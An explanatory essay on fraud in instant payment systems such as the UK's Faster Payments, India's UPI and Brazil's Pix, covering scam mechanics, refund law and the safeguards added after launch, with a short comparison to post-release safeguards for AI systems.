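# Adding safeguards after launch: what instant payment systems suggest for AI deployment

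## What is an instant payment, and why is fraud hard to undo?

An instant payment system moves money between accounts at different banks within seconds, at any hour, and payments normally can't be cancelled. The United Kingdom launched Faster Payments in 2008, India launched the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) in 2016, and Brazil launched Pix in November 2020. People use these systems through ordinary banking apps to split a bill, pay the rent or buy lunch from a street stall. Faster Payments carried 5.09 billion payments worth £4.2 trillion in 2024, according to *Following the Fraud*, a Royal United Services Institute study (Westmore and Owen, 2025). Pix carried 7.1 billion payments between institutions in December 2025 alone, half of them for less than R$36, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório Anual 2025*.

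Criminals started using these networks too, and in all three countries much of the protection against them came after the public was already using the service. Companies that release artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar decision about how much protection to build before launch and how much can safely wait.

Before instant payments, a bank transfer usually reached the payee a day or more after the money left the payer, and customers could send one only at certain times and places, according to *Fast payments* (2016), a report by the CPMI, a committee of central banks. Instant systems removed the delay, which had given people time to notice mistakes.

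### From the payer's tap to the payee's balance

Pix is a good example because Brazil's central bank runs both its directory of accounts and its settlement. The steps below follow Banco Central do Brasil's *What is Pix?* and the World Bank's *Case Study* (2022). A payment firm here means any bank or other company that holds accounts and sends or receives payments. The sending firm serves the payer, and the receiving firm serves the payee.

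1. The payer opens the app, logs in with a password, fingerprint or face, and enters a payment key: a phone number, email address, tax number or code that stands for an account. Scanning a QR code does the same job.
2. The app looks up the key in the shared directory and finds the account behind it. The payer enters an amount and confirms.
3. The sending firm checks the instruction and passes it to the central settlement system, which forwards it to the receiving firm. The receiving firm confirms that it can take the payment.
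4. The settlement system moves the sum from the sending firm's account at the central bank to the receiving firm's account there.
5. Both firms get a confirmation, the receiving firm makes the money available to the payee, and both customers get a notice on their phones.

Banco Central do Brasil aims for half of all payments to spend less than 2.8 seconds in the settlement system and for 99% to spend less than 4.6 seconds, not counting time spent inside the two firms. It settles each payment individually, and nobody can cancel a payment once it is settled.

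India and the UK settle payments differently. The receiving firm credits the payee at once, and the firms settle with each other later in batches, according to *How do fast payment systems work?* (2017) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. The later settlement gives a victim no extra time, because the receiving firm has already advanced the money and the payee can spend it.

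A card payment goes to a merchant that a bank or payment company has vetted, and the card network typically runs a dispute procedure, the chargeback, through which the customer's bank can reclaim the money. *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of India, points out that account-to-account transfers have nothing comparable. Slower transfers offer a cruder protection through delay. Brazil's DOC, an older type of transfer, settled the next day, so a customer who had second thoughts that evening had at least a chance of reaching the bank before the money moved.

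### One scam, minute by minute

In this invented example, Helen gets a call from a man who says he works in her bank's fraud department. He tells her that a thief is inside her account and that she must move £5,000 to a "safe account" straight away. The account he dictates belongs to Callum, a student who has lent it to a gang for £200. It is a mule account, one that criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. A second mule account, Joe's, is ready at another firm.

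| Time | What happens | What the firms can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Helen logs in on her own phone and confirms £5,000 to Callum's account. | Her bank has seconds. It has the right phone, the right password, a new payee and a large sum to go on. |
| 5 seconds | The money reaches Callum's account. | Callum's bank has had a moment to accept or refuse. The account is three years old and has a clean record. |
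| 4 minutes | The gang sends £3,500 from Callum's account to Joe's. | Callum's bank has had four minutes since the credit. |
| 7 minutes | Callum withdraws £500 in cash. | Callum's bank could refuse the withdrawal if it already suspected him. |
| 11 minutes | The gang moves Joe's £3,500 to a cryptocurrency exchange. | Joe's firm has had seven minutes, and knows only that a customer of another bank paid Joe. |
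| 35 minutes | The caller hangs up. Helen grows uneasy and rings her bank. | Her bank can take a report and start tracing. |
| 55 minutes | Helen's bank alerts Callum's bank. | Callum's bank freezes the last £1,000. |
| 80 minutes | Callum's bank alerts Joe's firm. | Joe's account is empty. |

Nobody in this chain could see the whole fraud in time to act. Helen's bank could see a worried customer paying a stranger, but not what happened next in Callum's account. Joe's firm had the least evidence, because his account received money from another mule, not directly from a victim. Investigators call such an account a second-generation mule.

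The gang in this story works faster than average. Westmore and Owen used Lloyds Bank data on £7.2 million that left known mule accounts between June and August 2024. Nearly 28% of the money those accounts received left within 15 minutes, and another 25% left within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day. Since a little under half was still there after an hour, a victim who reported the fraud at once might have saved a good part of the money if the firms had also acted at once. The data come from a single bank, which also paid for the study, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. The Reserve Bank of India relies on the same idea when it writes of a "golden hour" after a fraud.

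Most victims miss that hour. A fake investment scheme can go unsuspected for months, and Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, had to allow for long delays between the scam and the claim.

Mule accounts are also hard to spot. About 60% of those in the Lloyds data were more than a year old and about 20% were more than five years old, so tighter checks on new customers would have missed most of them. Some owners know what they are doing, while others answered a fake job advertisement, acted under threat, or believed they were helping an online partner who was in fact a fraudster. The money does not always leave by the route it came in on. Of the outgoing payments, 57% were made through Faster Payments, nearly a fifth by debit card and about a tenth in cash. Westmore and Owen expect criminals to make more use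 of routes other than Faster Payments as banks tighten their checks on transfers. This movement of fraud to payment routes or methods that a new control does not cover is called displacement.

Faster Payments carried 96% of this type of scam in the UK in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how far speed is to blame. People in Britain normally use Faster Payments to send each other money, so most of these scams would run over it even if speed made no difference. The emptying of the mule accounts is better evidence that speed contributes, because it shows how criminals use the minutes they have.

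### Why the law protected some victims and not others

Helen made the payment herself, and for a long time that determined who bore the loss. Her case is an authorised scam, in which a criminal deceives the victim into making the payment. Official UK texts call this an "authorised push payment (APP) scam". In unauthorised fraud, somebody makes a payment without the account holder's consent, for example with stolen login details.

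US rules define an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer starts, without authority and without benefit to the customer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that if a caller tricks a customer into reading out a passcode and uses it to move money, the transfer is unauthorised, and the customer's carelessness cannot increase their share of the loss. If the same caller persuades the customer to type in the transfer instead, it falls outside the definition.

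UK law similarly distinguishes unauthorised payments from authorised ones. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a firm must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds. In cases such as a stolen card, the regulation headed *Payer or payee's liability for unauthorised payment transactions* allows the firm to make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss. These rules did not entitle customers to a refund when a scammer tricked them into authorising a payment.

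Fiona Philipp tried to get protection from the courts instead. In 2018 criminals deceived her and her husband into sending £700,000 from her Barclays account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The couple gave the instructions in person at a branch, and Barclays phoned her before each of the two payments to ask whether she wished to go ahead. She said yes both times. These were not instant payments, but neither the slower process nor the phone calls prevented the loss. She argued that a bank with good reason to suspect fraud should not carry out its customer's order.

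The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). It held that a bank acts as its customer's agent and has a strict duty to make a payment that the customer has clearly ordered. The bank is not entitled to judge whether the payment is wise, and refusing would break the contract. Mrs Philipp's lawyers relied on older cases in which a bank had to stop and ask questions because somebody acting for the customer, such as a company director, seemed to be stealing from that customer. The court said those cases were different because a dishonest director has no authority to steal from the company, so the order is not really the company's, whereas Mrs Philipp gave the order herself.

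The principle is sound, since few people would want a bank that could withhold their money whenever it disliked their plans, but it created poor incentives. Firms paid for unauthorised fraud, so they had good reason to strengthen logins. The customer usually paid for an authorised scam, and the receiving firm, the only one able to watch the mule account, had little to lose. The Reserve Bank of India now calls account takeovers negligible and says that most fraud consists of authorised scams. That is a regulator's judgement of a system it oversees, but it fits what one would expect when logins improve and customers remain as easy to deceive as before. In the UK, unauthorised fraud has not faded in this way, and card fraud still costs more than authorised scams.

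The Supreme Court treated who should bear such losses as a question for regulators, government and Parliament. Parliament had already answered it in an Act that became law two weeks before the judgment. That Act led to the UK's October 2024 requirement that payment firms refund most victims of authorised scams and split the cost.

### When a safeguard can act

Some safeguards act before the payment. Limits cap the loss from a single mistake, however persuasive the caller. On Pix, a customer's request to lower a limit takes effect immediately, while the firm reviews any request to raise one. A name check shows the payer whether the name entered matches the receiving account; the UK calls it Confirmation of Payee and the EU verification of payee. It might have warned Helen, unless the caller had a story ready to explain Callum's name. Device registration restricts what a phone can do for some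 hours after it is added. This is a strong defence against a thief with a stolen password, but it would not have helped Helen, who used her own phone.

After the payer confirms, a firm can still show a warning or hold the payment. UK payments normally have to arrive by the end of the next business day, according to *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, an opinion from the government's Regulatory Policy Committee. That deadline used to apply even when a bank suspected fraud. Since 30 October 2024, a sending firm with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud may wait up to a further 72 hours, according to *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*, a note from the law firm CMS.

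The Reserve Bank of India has proposed a blunter measure, a one-hour wait on transfers of ₹10,000 or more between accounts, during which the payer could cancel. Transfers above that size make up about 45% of reported fraud cases and 98.5% of the money involved, so most small payments could stay instant with little loss of protection. An hour would have been enough for Helen, who rang her bank after 35 minutes. The proposal also lets payers exempt a payment or a trusted payee, and the Reserve Bank concedes that a fraudster may talk the victim into using an exemption.

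After the payment, a firm can freeze what is left in the mule account and return it, as under Brazil's Special Return Mechanism (MED) for Pix, or somebody can refund the victim. The first option works only while the money is still in the banking system, and in Helen's case it recovers £1,000 at most. A refund works whenever she reports within the deadline the rules set, but it takes nothing back from the criminal. It moves the loss to a payment firm, and its effect on crime depends on what that firm does to avoid further losses.

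The remaining safeguards apply to the firms. Entry rules decide which companies may join the network and what capital and technical tests they need, and fines punish those that run their part of it badly. These measures are too slow to help Helen on the afternoon of the call, but they can apply to Callum's bank and Joe's firm before any scam begins. Newer payment firms received a disproportionate share of the money leaving the Lloyds mule accounts, and one firm received 20% of the value that moved on through Faster Payments.

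Adding any of these safeguards to a system that the public already uses is a retrofit. AI developers have two related practices. Staged release means giving an AI model first to a few users or with limited functions, then widening access as evidence arrives. Post-release mitigation is a safeguard, limit, correction or withdrawal that a developer or regulator applies to an AI system after people have begun to use it. Payments and AI are worth comparing because in both fields people discover many harms only through wide use, and both involve steps that nobody can undo, such as settling a payment or releasing an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Payments have the longer record, with dated launches and rules and years of counted losses, so they can provide evidence on how well retrofits work.

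## What protection did each system have at launch?

If Helen had sent her £5,000 over Pix using Callum's payment key, her app would have shown her his full name and tax number before she confirmed. Over Faster Payments in 2008, she would have seen only the name she had typed in. The designers of each system made choices like this before launch, and every later safeguard had to start from them.

The table shows eight systems as they were when they opened to the public. Besides the British, Indian and Brazilian systems, it covers PayNow, which lets people in Singapore send money to a phone number; Zelle, a service inside US banking apps; Australia's New Payments Platform (NPP); FedNow, which the US central bank runs; and euro instant transfers, which follow a common rulebook for banks across Europe.

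| System | Public launch | Who runs it | Did firms have to join? | Did the payer see the payee's name? | Value limit | Could money come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments (UK) | 27 May 2008 | The banks, through a joint company | No | No | £10,000 by phone or internet | No right of recall |
| UPI (India) | 25 August 2016 | National Payments Corporation of India | No | With a payment key, depending on the app | ₹100,000 a day | Only if the payee's bank could not credit the account |
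| Zelle (US) | June 2017 | Early Warning Services, a company that large banks own | No | Often a first name | Each bank chose | Only if the payee had not yet enrolled |
| PayNow (Singapore) | 10 July 2017 | Association of Banks in Singapore | No | Yes, with a payment key | Each bank chose | With the payee's consent |
| Euro instant transfers | 21 November 2017 | European Payments Council, which writes the rules | No (yes from 2025) | No (name check from 2025) | €15,000 | The sending firm could ask |
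| NPP (Australia) | 13 February 2018 | NPP Australia, a company that its members own | No | Yes, with a payment key | Each firm chose | The sending firm could ask |
| Pix (Brazil) | 16 November 2020 | Banco Central do Brasil | Yes, above 500,000 active accounts | Yes, with a payment key | No central maximum | The payee could send it back within 90 days |
| FedNow (US) | 20 July 2023 | Federal Reserve | No | No | $100,000 by default, $500,000 at most | The sending firm could ask |

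UPI has two reported launch dates. Raghuram Rajan, then governor of the Reserve Bank of India, launched it on 11 April 2016, but it ran as a pilot for the next four months, mainly among bank employees. The operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), opened it to customers of 21 banks in August (NPCI, 2016), and a later NPCI circular, *Compliance for successful Debit reversals* (2017), gives the launch date as 25 August. The August date is better for measuring how long protection took to arrive, because ordinary customers could not lose money over UPI before then.

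Pix also opened in steps, set out in the Central Bank of Brazil's *Resolution BCB 1* (2020). The directory of payment keys began restricted operation on 5 October, selected customers could make real payments at limited hours from 3 November, and full service began on 16 November.

### What the payer could see

Faster Payments, FedNow and the original euro scheme sent money to an account number without showing the payer whose it was. In the UK, the sending bank checked that the account number and sort code existed, and the money went to whoever held that account, whatever name the payer had entered. The consumer organisation Which? (2016) described the UK system this way in a formal complaint to the payments regulator eight years after launch. The industry was still working on its first name check, so the description also holds for 2008.

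PayNow, the NPP and Pix showed payers the recipient's name almost as a by-product of their directories. A directory that links phone numbers to accounts has to record who holds each account, and showing that name to the payer takes little extra work. UPI and Zelle also had directories, but what the payer saw varied by app. In all these systems, the name appeared because the payer had used a key, such as a phone number. An Australian who typed in an account number instead was not shown the name.

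Brazil's central bank required the payer's firm, after looking up a key, to show the payer the payee's full or trading name and tax number, and the name of the firm holding the account. The requirement is in Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto 217/2020–BCB* (2020), the paper on which its board approved Pix that August.

The same directory carried warnings between firms. A firm that suspected fraud could file a notice against a key, and a firm that looked up a key received any security information stored with it. Similarly, Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, already ran a business in which banks pooled data on risky accounts. FedNow let each firm keep a list of accounts it would not deal with, but the list belonged to that firm alone.

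The 2017 euro scheme was voluntary and had no name check. An EU regulation of 2024 required banks in the euro area to accept instant payments from 9 January 2025 and to let customers send them from 9 October 2025. By the second date, banks also had to offer a free name check on payments to an ordinary account number. Customers whose banks waited until October 2025 to let them send instant payments therefore got the check at the same time, while customers of banks that joined early had gone up to eight years without it.

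### Why speed and reach came first

The British objected that phone and internet transfers took three days, while the banks earned interest on the money in transit. A government-commissioned review by Don Cruickshank had criticised the payment schemes in 2000 for weak competition and innovation, and ministers had planned to give the Office of Fair Trading, the competition authority, powers to regulate them. The Treasury suspended that legislation in favour of a joint task force of officials, banks and consumer groups, which left the industry largely regulating itself.

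The Payment Systems Task Force announced its agreement in May 2005. *Payment Systems T/F Announces Faster Payments Service* (2005) described a new service that would clear payments the same day or the next, depending on the hour. Joining was optional. The banks were to work out the details, and the matters they had to consider included fraud prevention and "whether there is scope for payments to be revoked and recalled". The service that opened three years later moved money much faster than the agreement required, and had no recall feature.

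Membership of the UK's Faster Payments Service was voluntary, but its 13 founding members accounted for over 97% of all UK payments, according to The Global Treasurer's *Faster Payments Service passes the £200m mark* (2008). Two of them had not yet connected in the first week.

NPCI designed India's UPI to let people pay each other by smartphone, using a short address in place of bank details. Payers could push money out, and payees could send a "collect" request for the payer to approve. NPCI's press release for the April event presented UPI as a way to make use of growing smartphone ownership and the spread of mobile data (NPCI, 2016). The Hindu reported at the time that 29 banks had agreed to offer the service, so NPCI had reason to expect wide coverage without compelling banks to join. UPI's protection relied on proving who the payer was. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau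 lists two-factor authentication and end-to-end encryption among its features, and both work better against unauthorised fraud than against authorised scams.

Brazil had the broadest aims and the most power to pursue them. Banking there was already well digitised, but people still mostly used cash in shops, as the World Bank notes. Banco Central do Brasil wanted lower costs, more competition and wider financial inclusion as well as security. It wrote the rules and required every licensed institution with more than 500,000 active customer accounts to take part, so that payers and payees could both use the service through their own bank.

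These aims sometimes conflicted, and the board paper explains how the central bank chose between them. Small payment companies without a central bank licence could join if a larger participant sponsored them. The consultation draft had required these companies to hold R$2 million in capital and made the sponsor jointly liable for damage caused by their rule violations. Firms objected that heavy duties would make sponsorship too expensive, or that nobody would offer it. The final rules halved the capital requirement to R$1 million, narrowed the sponsor's duties and removed the joint liability. In exchange, the small companies came under the central bank's supervision, with minimum rules on operational risk, cybersecurity and money laundering. This was a reasonable compromise for a regulator trying to break up a concentrated banking market, but it admitted firms with less capital to a network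 where any of them could hold a mule account.

### Limits that protected the service from caution

Most of the eight systems had some form of value limit, which seems the simplest protection. The UK limit was £10,000 for phone and internet payments and £100,000 for standing orders, according to Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, and some banks started with lower limits. UPI's limit was ₹100,000 a day, according to The Quint's *RBI's Unified Payment Interface Is Now Live*.

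On Pix the central bank worried more that limits would be too low. A cautious bank, or one that earned fees from older transfers, could have strangled the new service by capping it at a trivial sum. So firms were free to set a cap, but only to reduce the risk of fraud or money laundering, and never below a minimum. Banco Central do Brasil's *Instrução Normativa BCB n° 20* (2020) fixed those minimums by comparison with what the customer could already do:

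- On weekdays between 6 am and 8 pm, for a payment to a familiar or pre-registered payee, a cap could not be lower than half the customer's limit for TED, an older type of bank transfer. From March 2021 the minimum rose to the full TED limit.
- For a payment by phone to a new payee, or for any payment at night, it could not be lower than the customer's limit for debit card purchases.

The second rule allowed firms to be stricter with new payees and at night, but did not require it. This shows that the central bank already saw new payees and night hours as riskier. A firm could set a higher cap for a customer on any criterion it chose, or have no cap.

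### Did anyone see the fraud coming?

Some people in the industry warned in print that faster payments would increase the risk of fraud. In February 2007, more than a year before the British launch, The Global Treasurer's *Faster Payments, Weaker Authentication?* (2007) warned that removing the delay would significantly increase banks' exposure to electronic fraud. It focused on the login, because banks would have about 15 seconds to establish that the person giving the instruction was who they claimed to be. Around launch, Stephen Ley, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, made a broader point to Electronic Payments International. He said the old process depended partly on banks having time to spot suspicious payments, and the new one would make it harder to detect and block fraud. Deloitte sells advice on such risks, so it had an interest in raising them, but Ley's reasoning is sound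 and applies to Helen's case as much as to a stolen password.

In Brazil, several institutions raised concerns about fraud in the 2020 consultation, and the central bank responded by adding an express duty for firms to have robust safeguards when they identified payers and payees, started payments and opened accounts. Both the sending and the receiving firm had to reject a payment on well-founded suspicion of fraud, whereas the bank in Mrs Philipp's case had a strict duty to pay. Slides that Banco Central do Brasil (2020) presented eleven days after the launch list an anti-fraud engine, transaction limits, a fraud marker and a timer that gave firms extra time to examine suspicious payments. Under the rules, firms also had to make paying "simple" and "without friction", and each firm had to work out how much checking was compatible with that.

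All three countries opened gradually, which might have let them learn about fraud before it became expensive, but they designed the trials to find other problems. NPCI said its pilot was meant to fix technical glitches and make sure that paying and collecting went smoothly. The pilot's users were bank employees, who suited that purpose but were a poor sample for studying scams, because they know how banks behave and criminals had little reason to target so small a group. The UK's phased start was meant to keep the service running "smoothly, securely and with complete reliability", according to The Global Treasurer's *A Payment Service for the 21st Century* (2008). In practice this meant limiting volume. The payments association Apacs reported 318,405 payments in the first three days and said it had deliberately staggered them (*Faster Payments service processes £200m in first three days*,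 2008). Pix's restricted stage lasted 13 days, which is too short for a mule network or many investment scams to become visible.

### Who paid when a scam worked

None of the eight systems launched with a general promise to refund victims of authorised scams. In the UK, Which? found that customers almost always bore the loss, and that the scheme compared using Faster Payments to using cash. US refund rules did not cover these scams on Zelle or FedNow. In India, according to NPCI's *Penalty for populating the wrong NBIN, processing returns for valid accounts* (2017), NPCI's guidelines allowed the payee's bank to return money only when it could not credit the account, for instance because the number was wrong or the account was closed, so a payment to a working mule account would not qualify.

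Two sets of rules made firms liable for their own mistakes. When the name check became compulsory in the euro area, a bank that failed to carry it out properly had to refund any payment that went astray as a result. In Brazil, Pix firms were responsible from the first day for fraud that resulted from failures in their own risk management. Other victims had to hope that their money would be returned. The Special Return Mechanism arrived in 2021, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025). Until then, the rules provided for a return only if the payee started it, and in a scam the payee was the criminal or a mule.

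## How did Brazil add controls to Pix?

When Pix launched, Brazil's central bank stopped banks from setting night-time payment limits too low. Less than eleven months later, in October 2021, it reversed that policy and required banks to let individuals send no more than R$1,000 between 8 pm and 6 am. Customers could still ask for a higher limit, but the increase no longer took effect at once. They could also register accounts in advance to receive larger sums. The cap works against robbers who force people to open their banking apps and callers who trick people into paying, unless the criminal can keep control of the victim until morning.

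Many more controls followed. The table lists the main ones by the date they took effect.

| In force | Control |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Night limit of R$1,000 for individuals |
| 16 November 2021 | Firms may hold suspicious money arriving in an individual's account for up to 72 hours; victims can claim through the Special Return Mechanism (MED) |
| November 2023 | The directory of payment keys records the reason for each fraud notice and the type of fraud |
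| November 2024 | Limits of R$200 a payment and R$1,000 a day on unregistered devices; firms must block Pix for customers whose fraud they have confirmed |
| July 2025 | The name on a payment key must match the tax authority's records |
| September 2025 | Cap of R$15,000 a payment for some firms; the 72-hour hold covers company accounts; daily fines for firms that ignore orders |
| 1 October 2025 | Banking apps must have a button for disputing a payment |
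| January 2026 | Firms need at least R$5 million in capital |
| 2 February 2026 | Firms must use a new version of MED, designed to follow money beyond the first account |
| 1 September 2026 | Recipients have 80 days instead of 30 to contest a return |

### Phones, names and flagged customers

The central bank announced the device limits in July 2024. It argued that they would make it harder for fraudsters to use a device other than the customer's own, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *BC faz ajustes nas regras do Pix* (2024). The same rules stopped anyone from creating, changing or moving a payment key on an unregistered device. Without this restriction, a thief could have moved a victim's key to another account and received money meant for the victim.

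Pix had shown payers the recipient's name since launch, but this protects them only if the name is true. A fraudster who could edit the name attached to a key could make a false payment look legitimate. Firms have had to keep names and tax numbers in line with the federal tax authority's records only since July 2025, more than four and a half years after launch. In March 2026 the central bank was still assessing the corrections firms had made, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *28ª Reunião Plenária* (2026), the slides from a meeting of Fórum Pix, where the bank consults the industry and users.

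The directory also became a better record of who had committed fraud. From November 2023 firms had to give the reason for each notice and the type of fraud, and the directory gave them more statistics. From November 2024 a firm that had confirmed a customer's part in a Pix fraud had to reject payments to and from the account. In September 2025 the central bank extended the ban to every account the person held at that firm. From October the directory stopped supplying the details linked to a flagged key at that firm, so payers could not use the key to complete a payment. These bans apply only at the firm that recorded the flag. Callum, the student who lent his account to the gang that robbed Helen, could still try another bank, which would be able to see the flag but would decide for itself how to respond.

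The central bank also dropped its launch policy of preventing cautious banks from restricting Pix too tightly. Until September 2025, firms still used the limits on TED, the older bank transfer, as the benchmark for Pix limits. Firms now set limits according to each customer's risk and behaviour. Customers can choose a limit of zero, and a firm can impose one if location services are off on the customer's phone.

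Firms can also delay a suspicious payment at either end. The sending firm can hold it for 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night while it checks. BC Notícias listed this measure alongside others that made fraud flags in the directory compulsory. The receiving firm can freeze the money for up to 72 hours after it arrives, then return it if it confirms fraud or release it if not. For almost four years, the 72-hour hold covered only individuals' accounts, so a gang could avoid it by using a company account. According to Banco Central do Brasil, payments from people to businesses grew from 6% of Pix payments in 2020 to 43% in 2025, so money arriving in a company account became less unusual.

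### How the Special Return Mechanism works

Before November 2021, a bank that found stolen money in a customer's account had no express contractual right to send it back. Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto do BC 119 2021* (2021), which proposed MED to the central bank's board, gives this as one reason returns worked badly. MED gave banks that right and a common procedure for returns. Firms could make fraud claims through it from 16 November 2021, exactly a year after Pix launched, according to the change log in Banco Central do Brasil's *Instrução Normativa BCB nº 766* (2026). MED also covers operational failures, but not disputes with sellers or payments to the wrong key.

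The original procedure had five steps:

1. The victim reports the fraud to their own firm within 80 days of the payment. The firm files a notice against that payment.
2. The receiving firm freezes what it can in the account that received the money, then examines the notice.
3. If the receiving firm accepts the notice, the victim's firm has up to 72 hours to request a return.
4. The receiving firm sends back what the account holds, up to the amount of the claim.
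5. The directory flags the recipient as a fraudster.

The second step is urgent, and in August 2025 the central bank had to clarify that firms must freeze the money as soon as the notice arrives. The fourth step limits what a victim can recover, because under MED the firms add no money of their own. If the account is empty, the victim gets no refund.

The central bank's monitoring found that fraudsters commonly spread the money quickly from the first account to others, and then spread it again from those, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto do BC 105 2025* (2025). The old mechanism could not follow the money through these transfers.

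The new version replaces the single notice with a search. The victim's firm opens a recovery case, and the directory traces payments outward from the original one. Settings limit the search by minimum payment size, number of payments, number of steps and the time between money entering and leaving an account. An algorithm then picks the payments most likely to have carried the stolen money and sends a notice to each firm that received one of them. Those firms freeze the money and have up to seven days to accept or reject the notice. If the accepted notices form an unbroken chain back to the victim, the victim's firm has up to 72 hours to start the returns. The directory then sends each firm in turn a request for whatever is still missing, up to the size of the payment that reached its customer.

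For this to work, the central bank needs to see transfers between two customers of the same firm, which firms have had to report to it since 25 November 2025.

A working group started on the design in June 2024, and the central bank published the rules in August 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's training slides for firms, *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). Firms could use the system from 26 November 2025, although at first it covered only the original payment. It became compulsory on 2 February 2026, as Correio Braziliense's *Pix* (2026) reported the next day, but the central bank's March timetable scheduled the deeper tracing for 11 May. Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolution BCB No. 546* (2026) also gave firms a grace period by ruling out proceedings over breaches of the relevant article between 2 February and 10 May.

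### One theft through three accounts

Suppose a gang tricks Marta by phone into sending R$1,000 to Bruno's account. The gang moves R$800 to Carla's account and withdraws the other R$200 in cash. It then moves R$500 from Carla's account to Diego's and spends R$50 of the rest. Another R$100 leaves Diego's account before Marta reports the fraud. Each of the three accounts is at a different firm.

| Account | Received | Left when Marta reports | Returned under the old rule | Returned when tracing reaches all three |
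|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno | R$1,000 | R$0 | R$0 | R$0 |
| Carla | R$800 | R$250 | Out of reach | R$250 |
| Diego | R$500 | R$400 | Out of reach | R$400 |
| Marta gets back | | | R$0 | R$650 |

Under the old rule, Marta's firm can send a notice only to Bruno's firm. Bruno is flagged, but Marta gets no money back, and the gang can use Carla's and Diego's accounts again the next day.

Under the new rule, all three firms receive notices. The directory first sends a request to Bruno's firm, which has nothing to return. It then requests R$800 from Carla's firm, the amount that reached her account, and receives R$250. Marta is still missing R$750, but the directory can request only R$500 from Diego's firm, the amount that reached his account, and it receives R$400. All three account holders get flags. Even if Diego's account had held R$900, Marta would have got only R$500 from it. The central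 bank's training example also starts with a theft of R$1,000, but the victim recovers all of it because the last account happens to hold enough, which real victims can't count on.

Whether a victim recovers money depends on the judgement of each firm along the chain. If Carla's firm rejects its notice after examining it, Carla keeps the R$250. Diego's firm may still accept its own notice and flag him, but his R$400 is no longer linked to Marta's payment, so she recovers nothing. Firms' ability to reject notices protects honest recipients. If Diego were a shopkeeper who had sold the gang a phone, his firm ought to reject the notice and let him keep the money.

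Tracing also has gaps. Some companies collect Pix payments in their own accounts on behalf of sellers, which hides the final recipient, and fraudsters have used these intermediaries to put money beyond MED's reach. The central bank plans rules for them in 2027. It has not yet connected MED to services that start a payment from outside the customer's banking app, although payments through these services grew more than eightfold in 2025, to 64.5 million. Cash withdrawals and crypto purchases take the money out of Pix. In 2026 Brazil introduced a delay on some transfers through crypto exchanges, which could give banks more time to act before the money leaves.

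### How much money came back

Victims filed about 1.5 million return requests in 2022 and 2.5 million in 2023, when the refund rate was about 9%. The training slides give an average of 9.3% of the disputed value for 2025 and describe the mechanism's effectiveness as limited. Such a small change is unsurprising, since the controls added in between did not extend returns beyond the first account.

Banco Central do Brasil's *27ª Reunião Plenária* (2025), from a Fórum Pix meeting that December, has monthly figures from before and after the dispute button launched on 1 October. Until then, victims had to find the right channel at their bank. The button let them select the payment in the app, describe what had happened and follow the claim there.

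| 2025 | Disputes | Share that firms accepted | Value disputed | Value returned | Share of value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to August, monthly average | 1.31 million | 26% | R$607 million | R$56 million | 9.2% |
| September | 1.28 million | 24% | R$712 million | R$73 million | 10.2% |
| October | 3.50 million | 12% | R$764 million | R$70 million | 9.2% |
| November | 3.40 million | 9% | R$881 million | R$63 million | 7.1% |

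Money went unreturned mainly because the accounts held too little. In November this accounted for R$696 million, or 79% of the disputed value. The value figures seem to cover mainly claims that firms had accepted, because firms rejected 87% of that month's disputes before checking for a balance to return, yet rejections could explain little of the missing money. Someone who pressed the button in November therefore had a worse chance of getting money back than 7.1% suggests.

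The button brought in far more complaints but few additional valid ones. Firms accepted 422,000 disputes in October, somewhat more than usual, and 298,000 in November, below the monthly average before the button existed. Many of the new complaints probably concerned problems that MED does not cover. Industry representatives had asked the central bank to create categories for commercial disagreements and payments to the wrong key, which suggests that firms were receiving many of both. The central bank refused. In March 2026 it began asking selected firms how to make the button clearer and harder to misuse, with new rules planned for October.

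These numbers are weak evidence of whether the controls reduced fraud. The disputed value in November was 45% above the average for January to August, but the button had made it easier to complain, and Pix itself was growing. The disputes before the button came to about 0.02% of the R$35 trillion that Pix moved in 2025. That share is not a fraud rate, because some victims never complain and some people who complain have not been defrauded.

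All these figures also predate compulsory use of the new system, so they are a useful baseline. A clear rise above 9% would be good evidence that tracing works. In March 2026 the central bank was still drawing up indicators to measure the system's effect.

### The 2025 thefts from payment firms

Until 2025, most controls on Pix protected customers. In July of that year, criminals instead stole from payment firms through C&M Software, a technology supplier that connects smaller firms to the central bank's network. Attacks through other suppliers followed. The central bank says nobody has ever successfully attacked its own systems, but acknowledges that criminals who attack participating firms increasingly use Pix to distribute the stolen money.

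On 5 September, the central bank introduced an emergency cap of R$15,000 per payment for firms without its licence and for firms that connect through a technology supplier. The settlement system automatically rejects larger payments, so the cap works even if a firm's own controls have failed. A thief trying to move R$10 million would have to make 667 payments, each giving someone another chance to notice the theft.

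The central bank let firms qualify for an exemption from the cap. Banco Central do Brasil's *26ª Reunião Plenária* (2025) lists the ways to qualify, which include using a supplier that has completed a new accreditation process or providing an independent auditor's report on the firm's security. Payments to the Treasury and to a compulsory savings fund for workers were exempt from the start. In December the central bank also gave firms that settle directly with it automatic alerts about low balances and unusual movements in their settlement accounts, and let them block those accounts themselves.

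SB24Horas reported that the central bank tightened supplier accreditation early in 2026. It also mentioned an attack on Banco do Nordeste, a state-controlled bank, so attacks had not stopped.

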